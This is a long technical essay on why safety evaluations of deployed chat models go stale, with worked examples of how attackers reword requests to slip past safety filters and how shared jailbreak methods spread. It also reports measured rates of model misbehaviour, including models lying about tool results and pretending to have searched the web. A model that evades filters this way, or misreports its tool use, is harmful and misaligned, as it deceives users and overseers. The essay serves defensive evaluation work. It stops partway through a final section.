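Let p(z) be the chance that a new model M₂ responds harmfully to input z. Suppose that this chance is L-Lipschitz, which means that it differs by at most L times the distance between any two inputs. Now turn the old inputs into the new ones by moving probability from some requests to others. Moving a share of the inputs by some distance changes the harm rate by at most L times that share times the distance. Adding up the moves in the cheapest plan gives L times the earth mover's distance. Sensitivity limits that distance, so

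|h(M₂, D(M₂)) − h(M₂, D(M₁))| ≤ L × ε × ‖M₂ − M₁‖

The left side is the size of the staleness error.

In the running example, let an everyday request and a sensitive one be one unit apart, and two requests of the same kind zero units apart. Their harm rates are 5 and 505 per 100,000, so L is 500 per 100,000. When the sensitive share grows from 1% to 3%, the inputs move by 0.02 units. The limit is therefore 500 × 0.02, or 10 per 100,000, which equals the staleness error. If an upgrade counts as one unit of model change, the sensitivity is at least 0.02. If it is exactly 0.02, an update a tenth as large could add at most 1 per 100,000.

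The limit is this tight only because the example measures distance by the kind of request, and all requests of one kind have the same harm rate. Measuring distance by the number of changed words would give a much looser limit. Asking which cleaning products are safe to mix differs by one word from asking which are deadly to mix. If changing one word can raise the chance of a harmful response from almost zero to 50%, then L is at least 0.5 per word. If users changed an average of one word per hundred requests, the limit would be at least 500 per 100,000, or fifty times the tested harm rate.

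Treating any two different requests as one unit apart avoids the problem, because a probability cannot change by more than 1. The earth mover's distance then equals the measure of mix used at the start of the running example. But the limit then allows a 2% change in the mix to change the harm rate by up to 2,000 per 100,000. A useful limit needs a distance that places requests close together only if the model handles them about equally safely, and evaluators can learn which requests those are only by testing the model on many kinds of request.

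The size of the model change is also hard to define. Two models with very different parameters can give nearly the same responses, and an edit to the system prompt can change the responses without changing any parameters. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction (2024)* presents as more realistic an approach in which the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. For a chat model, this would mean comparing the old and new models' responses to the same requests. A developer could then check an estimate of the limit against past releases by comparing how much the responses changed with how much the inputs changed afterwards.

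### A frozen model whose users adapt gradually

Suppose the developer stops retraining and leaves one model in place. The original framework assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data, so users' past experience with the model doesn't affect what they do. The inputs shift once, at release, and then stay the same. In the running example, the harm rate would rise from 10 to 20 per 100,000 on the first day and remain at 20. The results of a single test on inputs collected just after release would stay valid for as long as the model was in use.

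People take time to adapt to a deployed model. *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (Li and Wai, 2021) gives the example of a loan applicant who may need months to build a credit history that suits a bank's new classifier. Users of a chat model also need time to find out what it does well, and some will learn this only from other people.

Brown and colleagues add memory by letting each period's inputs depend on the previous period's inputs as well as on the current model. In one version, the inputs move a fixed fraction δ of the way towards D(M) in each period:

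Pₜ = (1 − δ)Pₜ₋₁ + δD(M)

If δ is 0.3 a week, the remaining gap is multiplied by 0.7 every week. The harm rate is an average over the inputs, so its distance from the eventual rate shrinks by the same factor. This calculation does not need the Lipschitz condition, so it holds even if changing one word of an input greatly changes the model's output.

| Weeks after release | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
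|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate per 100,000 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 15.1 | 16.6 | 17.6 | 18.3 | 18.8 | 19.2 |
| Gap still to come | 10.0 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The gap falls below 1 per 100,000 in the seventh week. Almost a third of the total change happens in the first week and less than a twentieth in the seventh, which favours testing more often at first. A developer who wanted to retest each time the harm rate moved by 2.5 per 100,000 would test on about days 6, 14 and 27. After that, the rate would never move that much again. How many tests are worth running also depends on what each one costs.

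A developer would first have to estimate the factor of 0.7, and could do so by applying Hardt's method of comparing successive changes to the share of sensitive requests. In the running example, that share would go from 1% at release to 1.6% after one week and 2.02% after two. The second change is 0.7 times the first, which implies that the share will level off at 3%. Two weeks of data can reveal that users are adapting, but they are not enough to estimate the final share precisely. Even with 100,000 separate conversations in each sample, the standard error of the ratio is about 0.14. A ratio of 0.56 would imply that the share levels off near 2.4%, and a ratio of 0.84 would imply nearly 4.8%.

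Steady decay is also only one possible pattern. In another version of Brown and colleagues' model, groups of users react to the same release at different times because some learn about it later than others. Suppose most users adapt in the first month and raise the harm rate from 10 to 18, while a slower group adapts in the fourth month and raises it to 20. The rate is flat for the two months in between, and a developer might conclude that the inputs had settled. An occasional late test would guard against this mistake.

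Brown and colleagues prove that the inputs to a frozen model settle if each period's inputs depend weakly enough on the previous period's that any difference between two starting distributions shrinks by some fixed factor every period. Otherwise, the inputs can alternate forever between two distributions under the same model. Drivers who avoid whichever road was congested the day before could cause this alternation even if a navigation service never updated its model.

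Memory also makes it harder for retraining to converge. In the earlier example where the outcome is 1 + εθ, retraining converges if ε is 0.6. It no longer converges if the outcome also includes 0.6 times the previous outcome. Each retrained model predicts the last outcome, so every change is 1.2 times as large as the one before, and the predictions grow without limit. The general condition becomes ε < 1/(1 + β/γ), which in this example halves the limit on the sensitivity ε from 1 to 0.5.

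If a developer replaces models often, the inputs may never reach the stable distribution that any one model would eventually produce. If a new model is released every four weeks and the gap from that distribution is multiplied by 0.7 each week, 24% of the original gap remains when the next model arrives. Conversations from the final week are therefore still partly a response to earlier models, but a test built from them is better than one built from the first week, when at least 70% of the gap remained.

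### Outside drift that does not stop

In all of these models, the inputs change only because of the models that the developer has deployed. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add exogenous drift:

Dₜ(M) = (1 − αₜ)D(M) + αₜPₜ

Here D(M) is the part of the data that depends on the model, Pₜ is an outside distribution that changes independently of the model, and αₜ is the share of the data that comes from Pₜ at time t. If αₜ is 0, the formula reduces to the original framework, and if αₜ is 1, the model has no influence on its inputs.

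The harm rate of a frozen model is then a weighted average of its rates on the two parts. Suppose the outside part makes up 30% of the inputs, and an epidemic raises the harm rate on that part from 10 to 30 per 100,000. The overall rate rises by 0.3 × 20, or 6 per 100,000, even if everyone who reacts to the model finished adapting months ago. So after a release, the developer can lengthen the time between tests only until outside drift becomes the main source of error. From then on, the speed of that drift determines how long a test result stays valid, and the developer can never stop testing entirely.

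Inputs from outside sources do not react to the model, so they weaken the feedback. If they make up a constant share α of all inputs, the condition for retraining to converge becomes (1 − α)ε < γ/β. Retraining may therefore converge even with a population that would otherwise react too strongly, provided enough of the inputs come from elsewhere. But the stable point now moves whenever the outside distribution or its share changes. Lee and Zrnic therefore measure the total performative risk that retraining adds compared with deploying the stable model of each moment. They show that this total is at most a constant times the initial distance plus the distance that the stable point travels.

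Simulations of both effects used data on 30,000 credit card customers, some of whose features could change in response to the model. When the outside distribution changed at random in every round, retraining did better the faster the outside share declined. When the outside distribution stayed fixed, retraining did better with a larger outside share. To judge whether old results will last, a developer therefore needs to know whether the traffic unaffected by the model is itself changing, not only how much of it there is.

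The formula assumes that the two parts mix without affecting each other. But an epidemic might also make people notice that one model answers medical questions well, which would turn some outside drift into endogenous drift. Rival developers' models also shape what people ask. Farina and Perdomo cite an earlier result for several developers who retrain at once and whose data depend on one another's models. If all the developers have the same ratio εβ/γ, the result guarantees convergence only when that ratio is below 1 divided by the square root of the number of developers. The limit falls from 1 for a single developer to 0.5 for four.

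### What online learning algorithms guarantee

In February 2026, Farina and Perdomo found a way to reach a form of stability without assuming anything about how people react. Their result concerns online learning algorithms, which update a model repeatedly as data arrive. Such an algorithm has "no regret" if, whatever data it receives, its average loss in the long run is no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Many standard methods have this property when the loss is convex, including some forms of gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters a little at a time in the direction that reduces the loss.

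Farina and Perdomo prove that if an algorithm deploys T models in succession, the uniform mixture of those models becomes performatively stable as T grows. To use the mixture, a developer picks one of the T models at random each time, with equal chances. Stability here means that, on the data the mixture brings about, no single model's average loss would be lower than the mixture's by more than a gap that shrinks towards zero. For convex losses in general, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many deployments.

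Even when the theorem applies, the latest model may never become stable, and the parameters and inputs may keep changing. In the example where the outcome jumps at a prediction of ½, no single model is stable, and retraining on only the latest data makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1. If the developer starts at 0 and retrains on all the data so far, the predictions go to 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and so on, approaching ½, while the outcomes keep switching between 0 and 1. The mixture is nearly stable because ½ is the best single prediction for an even mix of the two outcomes, although it is not the best prediction for the outcome of any one deployment.

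Deploying so many models is difficult. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) points out that a large social media platform might release a new model only a few dozen times a year. The paper's newer method needs a number of deployments that grows with d × log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters and ε is here the permitted shortfall. When the shortfall must be very small, this is far fewer deployments than the earlier method needs, and the paper proves that no method can do much better in the worst case. The number is still impractical for a language model with billions of parameters. If the original conditions of weak influence and a well-behaved loss hold, the developer can average the parameters of the models in the mixture to obtain a single stable model.

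Farina and Perdomo also extend the guarantee to users with memory and to outside drift. In that setting, the guarantee covers a sequence of models instead of a mixture. The sequence counts as stable if no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss over the whole period. Because this standard compares only average training loss on data that have already arrived, a sequence can be stable while the inputs keep drifting and the harm rate rises. A developer whose training process has this guarantee therefore still has to measure the harm rate on current inputs.

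## How attackers respond to a safety filter

A distribution map describes the inputs a model receives after release, but it doesn't explain why people chose them. When a model is behind a safety filter, part of the explanation is that people will reword a blocked request if an answer is worth more to them than the effort of rewording. Strategic classification theory uses this rule to predict which inputs the filter will receive after release, and how much worse it will perform on them than it did in testing.

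### Best response and manipulation cost

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game with two moves. First, a decision-maker publishes a classifier f, which assigns every input +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Then each person may change their input x to another input y, at a manipulation cost of c(x, y). The person's payoff is f(y) − c(x, y), and their best response is the y that maximizes it.

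Turning a rejection into an acceptance raises f from −1 to +1, a gain of 2. People whose inputs the classifier already accepts therefore don't change them. People whose inputs it rejects switch to the accepted input with the lowest cost if that cost is below 2, and otherwise change nothing. The 2 only sets the scale, so a cost of 1 is half the value of acceptance.

The decision-maker's score is the share of people for whom the classifier's output on the changed input matches the correct label of the original input. A harmful request that someone rewords until it passes the filter is still harmful, so letting it through counts as a mistake. An ordinary test can miss every mistake of this kind because it uses requests that nobody has changed in response to the filter.

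Suppose a filter scores each request from 0 to 1, with higher scores for requests that look safer, and passes those that score 0.5 or more. Harmful requests have scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and benign ones between 0.5 and 1, so the filter makes no mistakes in testing. After release, attackers can raise a request's score by rewording it, which takes 10 units of effort per point. If each attacker is willing to spend up to 2 units, they can raise a score by up to 0.2, which is enough for requests that start above 0.3. These make up 40% of harmful requests, so the share of harmful requests that pass rises from 0 to 40%. This is endogenous drift, because the filter itself gave attackers a reason to change their requests.

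### The social burden of a stricter threshold

The developer can stop these attackers by raising the threshold to 0.7. Even a harmful request that starts just below 0.5 would then need to raise its score by more than 0.2, which takes more effort than an answer is worth. But 40% of benign requests score between 0.5 and 0.7, and the people who send them must then rephrase or accept a refusal. If rewording takes them as much effort as it takes attackers, all of them will rephrase, with an average effort of 1. Averaged over all benign users, that is 0.4 each, or a fifth of what acceptance is worth.

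In Hardt and colleagues' game, the stricter filter gets a perfect score because every benign request eventually passes and the effort of rephrasing doesn't count. Milli and colleagues drew attention to this effort in 2019, and the field now calls it the social burden. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) measures it as the share of deserving people who must make an extra effort, which is 40% in this example.

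| Threshold | Attackers' cost per unit of score | Attackers who pass | Benign users who must rephrase or be refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 10 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 10 | 0% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 5 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0% | 80% |

At a cost of 10 per unit, the two percentages always add up to 40, so the developer can lower one only by raising the other by the same amount. This one-for-one tradeoff depends on the scores being evenly spread. If few benign requests scored just above 0.5, a stricter threshold would block far fewer of them.

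In the fourth row, somebody has shared a method that halves the effort of rewording. Attackers can now raise a score by 0.4, so those who start above 0.3 get past the threshold of 0.7, and the miss rate returns to 40% even though neither the model nor the filter has changed. If the developer reran the original test on stored requests, the result would be the same as before the method spread. To find the new miss rate, evaluators need recent attack attempts, or testers who know the methods attackers now use.

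Raising the threshold to 0.9 would stop the attackers again, but at twice the social burden. The result would be worse still if the shared method worked only for harmful requests, because rephrasing would still take benign users an effort of 10 per unit. Those with scores between 0.5 and 0.7 would find that too much effort, so the filter would refuse 40% of benign requests outright, and another 40% would need rephrasing.

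### Separable and general costs

The best threshold was easy to find because a single number, the score, determined every cost. Hardt and colleagues call a cost separable if it is the difference between a value for the new input and a value for the old one:

c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x))

In the threshold example, both c₁ and c₂ are 10 times the score. Hardt and colleagues point out that when a family buys books to improve a student's predicted success, a family going from 50 books to 100 pays for the extra 50.

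In their spam example, evading the filter makes a message less useful to the spammer. A spammer can delete a link to malware in seconds, but the message then no longer does what the spammer wanted. An attacker who disguises a request to a chat model may similarly get a worse answer. This loss is shrinking. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreaks reduced the benchmark performance of Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 by an average of 33.1%, but that of the far more capable Opus 4.6 by only 7.7%. Upgrading the model behind a filter can therefore make the filter easier to get past, even if the filter itself stays the same.

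With a separable cost, everyone who changes their input can choose the same new one, the accepted input with the lowest c₂. That input alone determines who gets through, so any filter, however complicated, does exactly as well in the game as some threshold on c₂. If a filter accepts even one wording with a low c₂, attackers can use that wording to get through, however strict the filter is elsewhere.

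This also makes the best filter easy to compute. The decision-maker takes a sample of labeled inputs, calculates each one's cost value, and tries the thresholds at which one more input could no longer pass. If the sample is large enough, the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes on it is close to the best possible. Hardt and colleagues tried the method on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers changed their reviews only a little and the estimate of their costs was wrong.

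For general cost functions, Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. In their proof, changing one input into another has a cost of either 1.5, which is less than the benefit of being accepted, or 2.5, which is more. Accepting an input therefore lets in everyone who can change to it at a cost of 1.5, whether or not they deserve it. These groups overlap, so the effect of accepting one input depends on which others are accepted. The problem stays hard even if the decision-maker knows the correct label of every input.

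An intermediate case is a cost equal to the lowest of several separable costs, as when an attacker can choose among a few methods. Computing the best filter is manageable for a handful of methods, but the running time grows exponentially with their number. There are a great many ways to reword a request, and each may be easy for some requests and hard for others. A developer therefore probably can't calculate the best filter in advance and has to observe what people do after release.

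### Who adapts faster

In this game, the filter stays in place while people respond to it. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower reacts. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the side that updates less often becomes the leader.

In spam filtering, whether the developer or the spammers lead depends on how often each side adapts. If a filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find the messages most likely to get past it, so the developer leads and the spammers follow. If the developer instead retrains the filter every few hours while spammers change their messages once a week, then for most of the week the developer has already retrained the filter in response to the latest messages. Spammers then do best to choose messages that will still work after retraining,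 which makes them the leaders.

When one side's gain is the other side's loss, following is never worse than leading. Zrnic and colleagues also found cases where both sides prefer the decision-maker to follow. In one case, a model predicts an outcome from a feature that people can inflate by up to 2 units. If they inflate it by m units, the best model reduces the feature's weight from 1 to 1/(1 + m²), so people gain m/(1 + m²).

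When the model leads, people inflate the feature by the full 2 units because they have no reason to stop sooner. They gain 0.4, and the model's loss rises by 0.4. When people lead, they stop at 1 unit, because any more would make the model discount the feature too heavily. Their gain rises to 0.5, and the model's loss rises by only 0.25.

An attacker's gain is mostly the developer's loss, so a developer who can retrain a filter faster than attackers adapt has good reason to do so. But an attacker who expects the developer to retrain within a day may save a new method for the most valuable requests, leaving few examples of it in the logs. The result also assumes that one side is much faster than the other and that the developer can tell how quickly attackers adapt. In practice, some attackers adapt within minutes, while others reuse the same prompt for months.

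Couto and colleagues found that faster updating can backfire when there are many decision-makers. They model banks that set either a moderate or a strict standard for loans. Good applicants can repay, and bad ones can either improve their finances or, more cheaply, fake them. Only strict banks can detect the fakes, but they also reject good applicants who don't make an extra effort. In each group, strategies that earn more than average become more common over time.

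With equal numbers of good and bad applicants, every starting point tested ended with all the banks being strict, the bad applicants still faking their finances, and all the good applicants paying the extra cost. The banks' decisions were all correct, but the social burden was at its maximum.

When 85% of applicants were good, a second outcome became possible, in which banks were moderate and bad applicants got loans by faking. In one set of simulations, 30% of starting points led to this outcome when banks and applicants adapted at the same speed, and 52% when banks adapted five times as fast. Under the paper's payoffs, a bank earns an average of 9.5 per applicant in this outcome and 17 when all banks are strict. Fast banks reach it more often because they relax their standards to win good applicants before those applicants get used to the extra trouble.

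Couto and colleagues suggest they may disagree with Zrnic and colleagues because their own model has a population of decision-makers. AI developers also compete for users. The banking model is mainly a warning about quickly loosening a filter whenever legitimate users complain, which is different from quickly retraining it on new attacks. Better detection almost entirely removed the dilemma. When moderate banks could recognise fakes, 96% of starting points led to moderate banks and applicants who improved honestly.

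### Imitation and secrecy

Few attackers need to work out a best response themselves, because they can copy a method that worked for someone else. In the equations Couto and colleagues use, the share y of people using a strategy grows in proportion to y(1 − y) and to the strategy's advantage over the alternative. For a given advantage, growth is slow when few people use the strategy, fastest when half do, and slow again when nearly everyone does.

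Suppose 1% of the attackers facing the filter with a threshold of 0.7 have learned the method that halves their costs. The ratio of attackers who use the method to those who don't doubles each week. 40% of those who use it get through, and nobody else does.

| Weeks since the method appeared | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers using the method | 1% | 4% | 14% | 39% | 72% | 91% |
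| Miss rate | 0.4% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 15.7% | 28.8% | 36.5% |

As ordinary users get used to a new model, their inputs change fastest in the first week. When attackers copy a method from each other, inputs change slowly at first and then faster, and this begins only when somebody finds the method, which may be months after release. A developer that tests often at first and then less and less could miss most of the rise in the method's use.

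Couto and colleagues cite earlier work in which the harm to a classifier shrank as people relied more on imitation. This may not hold for jailbreaks, because an attacker can paste in a working prompt word for word, while a loan applicant who copies a neighbour still has a different income and history.

One possible defence against both calculation and copying is to keep the classifier secret. Hardt and colleagues accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary, but they don't consider it robust, because details leak and outsiders can learn a classifier's rules from its decisions. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, examine what happens when people know only the past classifiers. In their model, people respond to a weighted average of those classifiers, in which each step back in time multiplies the weight by γ, a number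 between 0 and 1.

If the classifier never changes, the average of the past ones equals the current one, so hiding it achieves nothing. If the decision-maker keeps updating it, Shao and colleagues prove that hiding it can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes in the worst case, even though people are responding to out-of-date information. Depending on the circumstances, the factor is about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9, or about k, the largest number of different inputs that people could change into the same one.

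Part of the reason is that the decision-maker loses information. People who know the classifier leave their inputs unchanged when they cannot get past it. But people who have to guess may change their inputs even when it doesn't help them. The decision-maker then cannot tell which of up to k original inputs it is looking at, which makes it harder to learn from mistakes.

These worst-case results apply to decision-makers that learn by a fixed rule without randomness, when some available classifier would make no mistakes. They count every mistake equally, so a blocked recipe counts as much as a released weapon design. The results undermine the idea that keeping a safety filter secret makes its test result stay valid for longer, but they don't show that developers should publish their filters.

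### How quickly real detectors decay

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how a detector's performance on real jailbreaks declines over time. They collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 benign ones from February to December 2023, trained a detector based on a small open language model on the first month of data, and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

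The number of jailbreaks getting past the detector rose about 27-fold. Suppose one in 1,000 requests to the chat model in the running example were a jailbreak, and every jailbreak the detector missed produced a harmful response. Jailbreaks would then add 0.2 harmful responses per 100,000 at the start and 5.5 at the end, compared with a tested harm rate from all causes of 10 per 100,000.

Retraining the detector every week nearly eliminated the decay. At a threshold where the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of benign prompts, the miss rate over the whole period was about 4% without retraining and 0.3% with it. Each week the detector labeled the new prompts itself, and the researchers added these labels to the training data as if they were correct. Using human labels instead gave the same miss rate.

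This self-training worked less well when the detector started with one week of human labels instead of a month. With 0.3% of benign prompts wrongly flagged, the miss rate was 2.7% with weekly retraining and 4.4% with monthly retraining. Retraining on human labels kept the miss rate at 0.2% on either schedule. Self-training also failed when attacks changed abruptly. Piet and colleagues tested the continually retrained detector on two kinds of automatically generated attack that were not in their data. Among the prompts that had produced harmful responses, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

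The data are a limited test of the theory. Of the 3,900 jailbreaks, 3,000 are simulated uses of 76 prompts from a website where people voted for jailbreaks that worked. The researchers drew ten a day, favouring prompts whose vote counts were high or rising fast. The rise in the miss rate therefore partly reflects their assumptions about how votes relate to use. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to get around it. The people who wrote and shared these prompts were responding to chat models and to one another, so the drift was exogenous to this detector.

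A filter that attackers can probe may decay faster, and self-training could then make it worse. When an attacker rewords a request until it passes, the filter has labeled that request benign. In the threshold example, requests from the 40% of attackers who get through would all enter the training data as examples of safe requests. Retraining on human labels avoids this, provided people check the requests the filter passed as well as those it blocked.

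*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows a commercial filter made by the security company Sangfor after its deployment on March 30, 2026. By June, Sangfor had identified 15 new threats that required an update to the filter. The paper examines six of them: three new ways of disguising requests and three subjects that the filter had not learned to block.

On requests for help with gambling, the March version caught 43% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocked 18% of the harmless ones. On one of the new disguises, it caught 97% of the harmful requests but also blocked 67% of harmless requests written in the same style. A developer that tracked only the miss rate would have thought the filter was working well.

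The March version's F1 scores on six general safety benchmarks ranged from 77 to 94 out of 100. F1 accounts for both missed harm and wrongly blocked requests. The same version would have scored the same on these benchmarks in June, no matter how many new threats were getting through.

These results show that a filter can have serious gaps within three months of deployment, but they don't give its overall miss rate, because the researchers chose the six threats for how badly the filter handled them. Most of the researchers work at universities, but the paper also has co-authors from Sangfor. Some of the gaps may also reflect a broader definition of harm, since customers can ask a vendor to block subjects that its filter didn't previously cover.

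To get ahead of attackers, Sangfor automated most of the work of updating its filter. Its staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours on each new threat and could handle three or four a month. At that rate, they would have handled only about half of the 15 threats that appeared over about two months. An automated system now generates training examples, retrains the filter and checks the result in 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. It dealt with 14 of the 15 threats, and staff took over the other after the system failed twice. These times don't include the period before anyone notices a threat. For example, the system's automatic search for new subjects alerts staff only after it has found at least 30 similar conversations.

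*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025), by contrast, found that real jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking, and that toxic responses became rarer over time. It concludes that defences have been improving while users' strategies have stayed much the same. This is good evidence against assuming that every filter faces increasingly sophisticated attacks. However, a prompt can be new to a filter without being complex, and Piet and colleagues' detector became less effective over time on prompts that people had written by hand. The fall in toxic responses could also come from better-trained models, in which case it would be weak evidence of how long a fixed filter remains effective.

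### Where the theory fits language models badly

To set the threshold at 0.7, the developer had to know that rewording costs 10 per unit. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for a chat model, and it would take more than one figure, because finding a way past the filter and using it take different amounts of effort. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. Yet the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested.

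Making a bypass method harder to find protects a filter less if attackers share what they find. If finding one takes 40 times as long but 40 times as many people use it, the search time per user is unchanged. Hardt and colleagues leave sharing out of their game, where each person has to make their own effort.

People also misjudge how much effort a change takes and how likely it is to work. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh losses and unlikely events, to describe two ways a classifier built for perfectly rational people can fail. One is over-defence, which means guarding against changes that people never make. Suppose attackers in the threshold example overestimate the effort of rewording and give up if they need an increase of more than 0.1. A threshold of 0.6 would stop them all, so a threshold of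 0.7 would burden another 20% of benign users without stopping any more attackers.

The other is under-defence, when people do more than a rational person would. If attackers will spend up to 3 on an answer worth 2, they can raise a score by 0.3, and 20% of them pass the threshold of 0.7. Developers can check such assumptions by using logs to follow users whose first request the filter blocked. They can measure what share try again and how far their scores rise before they succeed or give up. This would show what people are willing to do, although it would miss attackers who switch accounts.

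The theory also assumes that people know the classifier and make one well-chosen change. Attackers on a chat model usually learn by trial and lose little when an attempt is blocked. Suppose a filter misses 0.3% of harmful requests, like the retrained detector of Piet and colleagues, and each new wording has the same independent chance of passing. An attacker would then have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 1,000. Real attempts are not independent. Wordings similar to a blocked one will often fail too, but an attacker who learns from each refusal will succeed sooner.

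Under the same assumption, an attacker needs an average of 333 attempts to succeed. If each attempt costs 0.001, on the scale where an answer is worth 2, the average total is 0.33, and the attack is well worth making. If the developer closes accounts after repeated blocks, raising the cost to 0.01 per attempt, the average total is 3.3, and the attack is no longer worth making, even though the miss rate is still 0.3%. Developers who report a filter's miss rate should therefore also state how many attempts an attacker can make before losing access, and reconsider the result if that number changes.

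## Building a pre-release test from recent conversations

Before a release, a developer has records of what people asked the previous model, but doesn't know how users will react to the new one or how much effort attackers will spend on it. In a deployment simulation, the unreleased model responds to recent real conversations, and the developer measures how often its responses are harmful. For an upgrade from model M₁ to model M₂, this gives h(M₂, D(M₁)), the new model's harm rate on the old model's inputs. The developer treats the result as a forecast of h(M₂, D(M₂)), the new model's harm rate on the inputs it will receive after release.

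Williams and colleagues checked such forecasts against what happened, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026.

### How the simulation works

The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message. The new model then writes the next response, in a test environment as close as possible to the one that will serve users. It writes only one response per conversation, because simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

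Next, an automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, then freezes the grader's instructions for every item. The forecast for each misbehaviour is the share of responses that the grader labels as showing it. After the release, the same grader uses the same instructions to label a sample of the new model's real conversations.

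Real conversations also make the test hard for a model to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the items in each group of traditional evaluations.

The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine were forms of misalignment, such as lying about the results of a tool. GPT-5 was the grader. For the three earlier models, the researchers made their forecasts in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts in March 2026, before the release, and replaced them in April after making the test environment more realistic. The final forecasts did not come entirely before the release, but the researchers made them before looking at the real rates.

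The sample included only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software. Somebody planning a crime may well prefer a temporary chat, so the real rates in the study may not hold for ChatGPT as a whole.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's usual test for forbidden content consists of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared how well these prompts and the simulation predicted whether a harm rate would rise or fall with a new model. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where neither the old model nor the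 new one failed on any prompt, so the test predicted no change. The simulation's one miss was for GPT-5.2, where it predicted that sexual content would become rarer, but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 responses.

The forecast rates were also fairly close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so if the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

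That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others under every model, and any forecast that captures these differences will correlate strongly with the real rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that just repeats GPT-5.2's real rates.

Williams and colleagues' own main test had a similar result. They had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model, and the data did not support this. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Here are six of the forecasts, as rates per 100,000 responses:

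| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The simulation forecast that it would become much rarer, but it became three times as common. The forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000 came from only three or four responses in a sample of about 200,000 conversations, but chance cannot explain the error, since the real rate would have produced about 70.

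The simulation did better when rates changed a lot. It was more accurate than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. A developer learns which group a misbehaviour belongs to only after the release, and the size of the forecast change doesn't help much to predict whether the forecast will be more accurate than the old rate. For six misbehaviours, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of about two or more. In three of these cases the forecast was closer to the new model's real rate than GPT-5.2's rate was, and in the other three it was further away.

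The simulation gave better estimates of GPT-5.4's rates than the difficult prompts did for 6 of 9 kinds of forbidden content. The count was 8 of 9 before the researchers corrected a mistake that had made the difficult prompts look worse. Because they made this correction after seeing the outcomes, they do not count the result as confirming their prediction.

Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only important new form of misalignment that the researchers knew of in the whole period. The audit for new misbehaviour would have found it before that model's release. But this is a single case of a fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence that the audit would notice something rarer.

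### How much the old inputs cost

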